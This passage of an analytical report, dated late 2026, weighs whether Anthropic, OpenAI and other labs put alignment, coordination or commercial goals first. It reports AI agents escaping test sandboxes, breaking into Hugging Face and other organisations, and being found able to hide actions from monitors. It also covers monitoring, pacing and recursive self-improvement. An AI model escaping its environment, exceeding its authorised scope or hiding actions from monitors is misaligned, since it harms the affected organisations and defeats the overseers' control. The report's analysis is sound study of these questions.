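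Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise the standards of others. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that if a company can set a good example from second place, it has less reason to lead, and that leading pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks they are, leading is not worth it. Settling the disagreement would require estimating how much danger Anthropic's example removes and how much its speed adds. Amodei offers only his view that the company's record validates the strategy.

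### From a pledge to pause to a request for speed limits

Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that under policies of this kind, the developer will delay releasing or even developing a model until the required safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must first make sure that consumers can't easily get it to do so.

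On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The argument is coherent, but a pledge to pause matters only when a company would rather continue, and competition is the most predictable reason it would. The revised policy was therefore much weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back development for the sake of alignment.

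Anthropic began asking for stricter laws while it loosened its own rules. In 2025 it had supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that disclosure was no longer enough and proposed regulating advanced models like aircraft. Outside testers would assess how much each large model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, how likely people were to lose control of it, and whether it could automate AI research in ways that make the other dangers worse. The government could then block an unsafe model's release. Amodei thought regulators might later need stronger powers, but he didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

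By September Amodei wanted to slow development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the pauses proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about misbehavior from them. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

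The September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step at once and alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
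3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls this pacing and says it doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

On November 30 he turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, sets them out in some detail:

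1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they start training it and before they use it internally, as well as before its general release. They also make serious incidents public.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models. Regulators can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
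4. After a large advance in capability, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. A regulator can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability level without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is the least familiar of these. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with no human involved. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Without a wait, a lab can immediately use each new model to help build the next, and if each model shortens the time to its successor, the generations come faster and faster. A 90-day wait would let at most four models a year help build their successors, and a 60-day wait at most six. The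 real numbers would be lower because training also takes time. Human researchers would use the wait to study the new model.

Anthropic's recent history gives an idea of how much this would change. The company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If each had counted as a large advance, a 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until October, when its two successors were finished or nearly so. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Under that rule, the July model's wait would have ended by the middle of August. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, so it hardly limits anything at present. Its main use is to test whether such a rule can work inside a company.

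### Staff moves, training pauses and a delayed model

In April 2026, around the time Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and some pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) switched to security and safeguards. According to Gizmodo, the company wrote that this effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

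Three months later, the company reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure what the models could do. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment had given them access to the internet. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions online during a separate test, in which the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

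It responded by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. According to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, it also stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, and a badly designed one can teach it to cheat. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. Fortune (2026) describes a new system that monitors a model as it works, ends the task if the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, and alerts a person.

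Pausing these environments is more specific to alignment than anything else on the list, because they shape how a model behaves. But almost any company would do something similar after its products had broken into other people's computers, since even a firm interested only in profit would want to avoid lawsuits and lost customers. The pause therefore doesn't distinguish Anthropic very well from a company with different priorities.

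The delay announced on November 30 is better evidence, since Amodei says no actual or suspected incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, though smaller-scale research continues. The company has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

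Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Google has released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. But Amodei hoped pacing would gain a year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

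The delay also seems to conflict with Anthropic's warning in February that a developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic will slow down alone only while it remains among the leading developers. That would explain why it accepts a delay of weeks and asks Congress for anything more.

### How fast Anthropic is still going

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August 12 and October 29. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use in research, though it is unsure of this number too. Anthropic's researchers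 still use Claude mainly as an assistant, and METR heard that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

Other measures of Claude's contribution look more dramatic but are less reliable. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Claude also writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, but code is only one part of research, and more code doesn't produce proportionally better models.

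If METR's central estimate is right, the six-week delay leaves most of the acceleration in place. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would make 2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. To return to the old rate by pausing alone, it would have to stop for half of every year. The delay could still be useful, because time before a large training run may be worth more than time at some other stage.

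Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after the first pacing essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, though one critic's account isn't firm confirmation. New releases don't contradict pacing, since Amodei has never proposed to stop them. But they mean the delay has cost Anthropic little revenue so far, because it affects a model that customers wouldn't have had for some time anyway.

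The company's stock-market debut on November 19 makes the delay harder to interpret. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been rewarding caution, which would make the delay weaker evidence of the company's priorities. The price rise doesn't prove this, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, when the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at the close of trading, as Tech Trenches points out.

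Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The objection is fair, but the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Even the blog's author believes that some date moved. According to the blog, the prospectus said the delay was to protect the weights from theft, whereas Amodei's essay adds alignment as a reason. If security was the main reason, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic puts alignment first, since almost any strategy calls for better security.

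### The missing safety case

Amodei says that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He thinks Anthropic's whole strategy depends on the belief that competent engineering and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he sees no explanation of why safeguards would also work for much more capable systems, or why Anthropic would notice in time if they didn't.

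Amodei argues that current models are now capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which Mowshowitz values because they often contain embarrassing or alarming information. He doubts that a legal requirement to write them would achieve as much, since a company could satisfy the law with one document and keep its real assessment in another. Anthropic already wrote a compliance document for California's AI law, separate from its own policy.

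An outside review by METR (2026) in May supports part of the complaint. It found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and question framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably well before fully automating it. By November, METR estimated that such a speedup had happened.

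That estimate may also have consequences under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, believes that Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report on where the company stands under its policy.

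None of this is a general argument that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely. Anthropic calls detecting and preventing such misbehavior "unsettled science" and cites this as one reason it supports coordinated pacing. That is more candid than Amodei's confidence that the risks can be very small, and it makes Mowshowitz's question harder to avoid. If the science is unsettled, Anthropic needs to say what result would make it stop.

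### What the evaluators can see

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

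Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but thinks it "has not entirely survived contact with reality". The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other AI companies and could leak it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Withholding them is a reasonable precaution, but they can matter for judging a model's risks, so Anthropic decides whether its evaluators get some of the evidence they need.

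The small number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

METR's November report on the pace of research came from an earlier, separate arrangement but ran into a similar conflict. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The redactions are weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities,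 because a company that wanted to slow the whole field would have good reason to withhold this information, and so would one that only wanted to keep its lead. The decision to invite METR in is stronger evidence, because the report contained a finding that Amodei's critics could use against him.

### Does rejecting a pause rule out coordination-first?

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

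The worry about authoritarian states applies if the United States or Anthropic pauses alone, but it largely disappears if China stops too and each side can verify it. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters, a question Mowshowitz attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander. Amodei hasn't said no, but his other two reasons suggest he would, because a universal pause would still postpone the benefits and would be unnecessary if AI can be built safely. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had endorsed keeping the option of a verified joint slowdown or pause, which is compatible with thinking that a pause would be a mistake now.

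Rejecting a pause doesn't rule out a coordination-first strategy, because a binding limit can also be a speed limit or a safety standard. The law Amodei wants would let regulators stop Anthropic from training a model, and a mandatory wait would slow the research that has doubled its pace. A company that refused to train its next model until Congress passed such a law would be putting coordination first, even if it opposed a general pause.

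Anthropic wants coordination and has supported it through the election spending described earlier. But it intends to begin pretraining in January if its own security and alignment work has gone well enough, whether or not Congress has acted or any competitor has agreed to slow down.

### Verdict as of November 30, 2026

This report classifies Anthropic's stated priority as alignment-first, with moderate confidence. Amodei has said fairly clearly that if alignment fell behind, the company would extend the current delay, and that it would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Confidence is only moderate because he names no test result or threshold that would trigger a stop, and because the company's formal policy moved the other way in February. His promise is newer than that policy, but a promise made in an essay is easier to abandon than a formal policy.

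Anthropic's conduct is also alignment-first, again with moderate confidence. Postponing a major training run and moving senior technical staff away from capability work both fit that label, and they are different kinds of sacrifice. A mechanical count of the two could justify high confidence, but both mix alignment with ordinary security, nearly everything known about them comes from Anthropic, and the company announced them less than two weeks after its shares began trading.

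Strategic advantage is the most plausible alternative. Amodei insists that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, and he supports export controls on chips. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A company trying mainly to keep America ahead would probably not delay its next model by six weeks while Google carried on, although it might do so to stop China from stealing the weights.

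What Anthropic does in January should help to separate these explanations. If the weights are secure by then but alignment is not, an alignment-first company would keep waiting. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to tell the public whether Anthropic did.

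## OpenAI: automated research and a ceiling on superintelligence

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its current strategy on November 30, 2026, the same day Amodei published his second pacing essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how much smarter than people they will let superintelligence become. OpenAI also plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

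### The November proposal

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles for shared standards. One is a ceiling on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people become more capable. The other is a series of capability thresholds, where a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is roughly whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. The ceiling would apply even to a developer whose safeguards were good enough to pass every threshold.

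In the same post, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and want developers to keep competing while they work out common standards, so neither principle is a call to stop now. In a post on X, reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term, and that society will have to decide "soon" how much smarter than people AI should be.

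OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. It also expected that the world would eventually need an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, to inspect and audit the most powerful systems. The 2026 proposal includes no such authority.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit needs a unit, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. To score it, researchers use text it hasn't seen. For each token, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms. The result is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. Suppose two models each predict the same two tokens:

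- Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%: (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.
- Model B gives them 80% and 40%: (0.22 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.57.

Perplexity is *e* raised to that number, so it is about 2.8 for model A and 1.8 for model B. A perplexity of 2.8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A recent model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models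 gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model, and it would be about 50% in the range Pachocki gives.

He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Perplexity also works as a measure no matter how much of the research AI does. This matters because he thinks AI could rapidly produce many improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, just as it recently solved many open problems in mathematics. A cap on computing power would miss many of these improvements because they let developers get more out of the same chips.

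The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason in writing before they answer. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

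Pachocki concedes the point about reasoning, but this may weaken his argument less than it seems to. People can read a model's written reasoning, as long as it accurately records how the model reached its answer, but not what the model works out without writing anything down. Better pretraining lets models do more of this unwritten reasoning. Perplexity may therefore be a poor measure of intelligence but a decent warning that models are becoming harder to monitor.

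Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't normally use. Microsoft was able to publish a comparable score, 0.819, only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A binding limit would also give a company close to it a reason to make its model look worse than it is, which it could easily do by choosing test data on which the model does badly.

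### No number, enforcer or timetable

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also give no timetable. A week earlier, Pachocki had given an example of a milestone, suggesting that developers might have to wait for a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. But he didn't say how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

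OpenAI could fill some of these gaps on its own, for example by announcing that it won't train a model that scores below 0.70 until the new monitoring methods exist. It would give up capability while rivals carried on, and outsiders could use its scores to check compliance if it kept publishing them. So far, the company has asked for a common limit but hasn't set one for itself.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

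The research plan is much more definite. In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

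Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki called for a slowdown the same day. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He says OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, though he doesn't think the research community as a whole should choose a great acceleration. Competitors in a race often each do something they would prefer nobody did.

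OpenAI's automated researcher could also work on alignment and help build defenses, which is a better argument for building it than keeping up with rivals. Much past progress on alignment depended on more capable models. For instance, people could monitor a model's written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing. But Pachocki expects AI's contributions to alignment and monitoring to come too slowly to keep up with pretraining if it accelerates as much as it could. If he is right, an automated researcher will widen the gap between capabilities and alignment unless OpenAI limits what the researcher works on or how quickly the company uses its results.

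OpenAI admits it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It promises to slow or stop development when the risk is unacceptable, and Pachocki adds that it will unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary. These promises are compatible with the 2028 goal if OpenAI postpones the date whenever safety work is late.

### Safety work before the summer of 2026

OpenAI's early record on such promises is poor. According to Fortune (2024), the company never fulfilled its 2023 pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the alignment team the company was declining its requests for more computing power. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it couldn't pursue its more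 ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Here OpenAI had to choose directly between alignment and other uses of scarce chips, and it chose the other uses, but that was more than two years ago. According to a more recent, unconfirmed figure, OpenAI is moving 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety work. The company doesn't mention this in its main posts on safety and pacing from August to November, so the figure can't count as evidence.

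Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's safety institutions can delay a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested delays twice. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites his testimony as "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its oversight job.

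In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Putting research and safety under one person could give safety staff more influence over training or make it easier to overrule them.

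### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, during tests of their hacking ability. The tests ran on a network that was supposed to be isolated, and some tasks were deliberately impossible. The agents found holes in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and concluded that Hugging Face's servers might hold the answers, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. They gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts.

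OpenAI traces most of the activity to a research model that it began training in May or June and never intended to release. The company hadn't enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents ended up with a shared message board anyway. Pachocki points out that they didn't try to manipulate people. But they ignored other boundaries, which went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The incident was therefore a failure of alignment as well as of security.

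On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18 while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

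On August 7, a test gave OpenAI preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the level of hacking ability that its frontier safety policy classes as critical. As a further restriction, OpenAI limited work on Astra to more secure research environments. The number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% in the following week, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

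A rough estimate from these percentages suggests that OpenAI slowed its most dangerous model considerably but hardly slowed this part of its research as a whole. If Astra-class models had 100 GPUs before the restriction, they lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. If 50 is a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from 393 to 384, or by about 2%.

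The new monitoring of OpenAI's models also adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers (running trained models, rather than training them), according to an estimate reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its inference it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the overhead would be 2% of the computing power used for all its inference.

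### The September pause and the shelved release

On September 20, another internal model used a gap in the network filters to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half more hours because an automatic stop failed. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If this alert was serious enough for the rule to apply, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

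OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models and had other agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found new ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then closed. It resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

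On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. As with Anthropic's pauses in the summer, a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, particularly two months after Hugging Face. Holding back a model so close to release is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than it would normally be. OpenAI also kept building successors, and its November chart of perplexity scores includes a GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model.

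| | Chosen in advance? | Known cost | Work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after Hugging Face | No, followed an incident | Research delays; no sum given | After two weeks; largest run on August 28 |
| Limits on Astra research | Partly; a test result triggered an existing policy | Astra-class GPUs down 59.2%, mostly offset elsewhere | Gradually, in more secure environments |
| September pause | No, followed an incident | "Real competitive cost"; no sum given | October 1 |
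| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Followed internal tests | Lost or delayed sales; no sum given | Unclear |

In the November proposal, Altman and Brockman cite the September pause as an example of caution that put OpenAI at a disadvantage. They say the company paused to do safety and security work, but don't mention the escape that prompted the pause. Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence of that company's priorities because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it.

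### Can a perfectly aligned AI be beyond control?

Altman and Brockman's argument for the ceiling affects how to classify OpenAI. They write that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This seems contradictory at first, because a perfectly aligned system should let people stay in control if they intend to.

But you can have someone on your side without being in charge. A surgeon may want exactly what the patient wants, but a patient under anesthesia can't supervise the operation or call it off. People might be in a similar position with a superintelligent adviser. They could approve or reject each of its plans, but their approval would be a formality if they couldn't understand the plans or predict the consequences.

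The danger also depends on what the system is aligned to. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, in which a model tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, in which it acts on good principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflicting. He considers value alignment more important in the long term. A model with excellent values might still act on its own judgment where people would want to decide for themselves.

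A defender of alignment could reply that such a system isn't perfectly aligned. If people want to understand and decide, a perfect assistant would explain its plans, or hold back when it couldn't. The ceiling would then be unnecessary, because the AI would keep to one by itself. I think the reply is correct but of little practical use, since nobody would know that a system was perfectly aligned. People would be relying on tests of a mind they no longer understood, and a well-disguised failure would pass those tests too.

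The proposal seems to mix these two worries. If the worry is that nobody can verify alignment, better monitoring should allow the ceiling to rise, but if people would be unable to follow what even a verifiably aligned AI is doing, the ceiling should rise only as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman accept both better monitoring and more capable people as reasons for raising it, and don't say whether either would be enough alone. A generous reading of the monitoring reason would make the ceiling one more alignment test.

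Taken at face value, though, the argument means that alignment can't be OpenAI's only priority, because even complete success on it could end in a loss of control. OpenAI also needs a limit on superintelligence. Alignment can still be necessary, and in the short term it may matter most.

OpenAI wants other developers to accept the limit, but it isn't coordination-first, because it hasn't made their agreement a condition for training its own next model. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it. This is a promise about how OpenAI will build superintelligence, and the company could claim to be keeping it without any agreement from other developers.

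### Verdict as of November 30, 2026

OpenAI's stated priority for the models it is building now can be classified as alignment-first with moderate confidence. It has said it would slow or stop if its safeguards fell behind, and Altman names alignment and monitorability as the immediate limits on progress. For superintelligence, its position combines alignment and coordination, so a single label would be misleading.

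OpenAI's conduct also seems closest to alignment-first, though confidence in this classification is low. The strongest support is that OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment, and shelved a model that failed internal tests. But both decisions came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, which makes them weaker evidence. Publishing the perplexity scores was a small sacrifice for coordination, since they help competitors see where OpenAI stands. It may also have been good advertising, because the scores show rapid progress in 2026.

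The main alternative is that OpenAI puts staying at the frontier first and treats safety as a limit on how it does so. Pachocki's explanation of why the company pursues self-improvement fits this reading better than it fits any of the three strategies. So does what happened in August, when researchers who couldn't use computing power for Astra used most of it for other models.

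## Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have described what they would do if safety work fell behind. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published much less about this, and much of it comes from a single executive. A company's reputation is no substitute for a stated strategy, and the lack of one doesn't show that the company only wants money.

"No identifiable priority" means that the public evidence can't separate the possible explanations. "Commercial priority" is a claim about the company, and it needs evidence that the company chose revenue or market position when these conflicted with alignment, limits or defense. Selling products isn't evidence, since all the labs do it. If two companies each release a model on schedule, but only one chief executive did so after refusing the safety team's request for another month, and nobody at the other company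 had asked for a delay, only the first release is evidence of a commercial priority.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that people can solve the technical risks of AI only if they give themselves enough time, and that at present they aren't doing so. He proposed a US standards body that would be funded mostly by industry and modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

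The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier-class, wherever it was built and whether or not its weights were open. At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological knowledge and attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

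Hassabis's plan was gentler than that of Amodei, who wanted a government agency that could block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped his proposed body would be operating before the end of the year.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that the body would find out whether models are dangerous with "no plan for what to do once they are". The complaint is a little unfair, because a mandatory test would keep a failed model off the American market. But the test comes just before release, when a lab could already have used the model internally for months, including to build its successor. Hassabis also doesn't say what finding would trigger a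 slowdown or who could order one.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubted that foreign labs would submit to American approval, since access to the US market is the only incentive Hassabis offers. China had just called for a global organization open to every country.

By September, Hassabis's essay had prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss an industry standards body, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). So far, Google has not had to give anything up as a result.

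### The British pact

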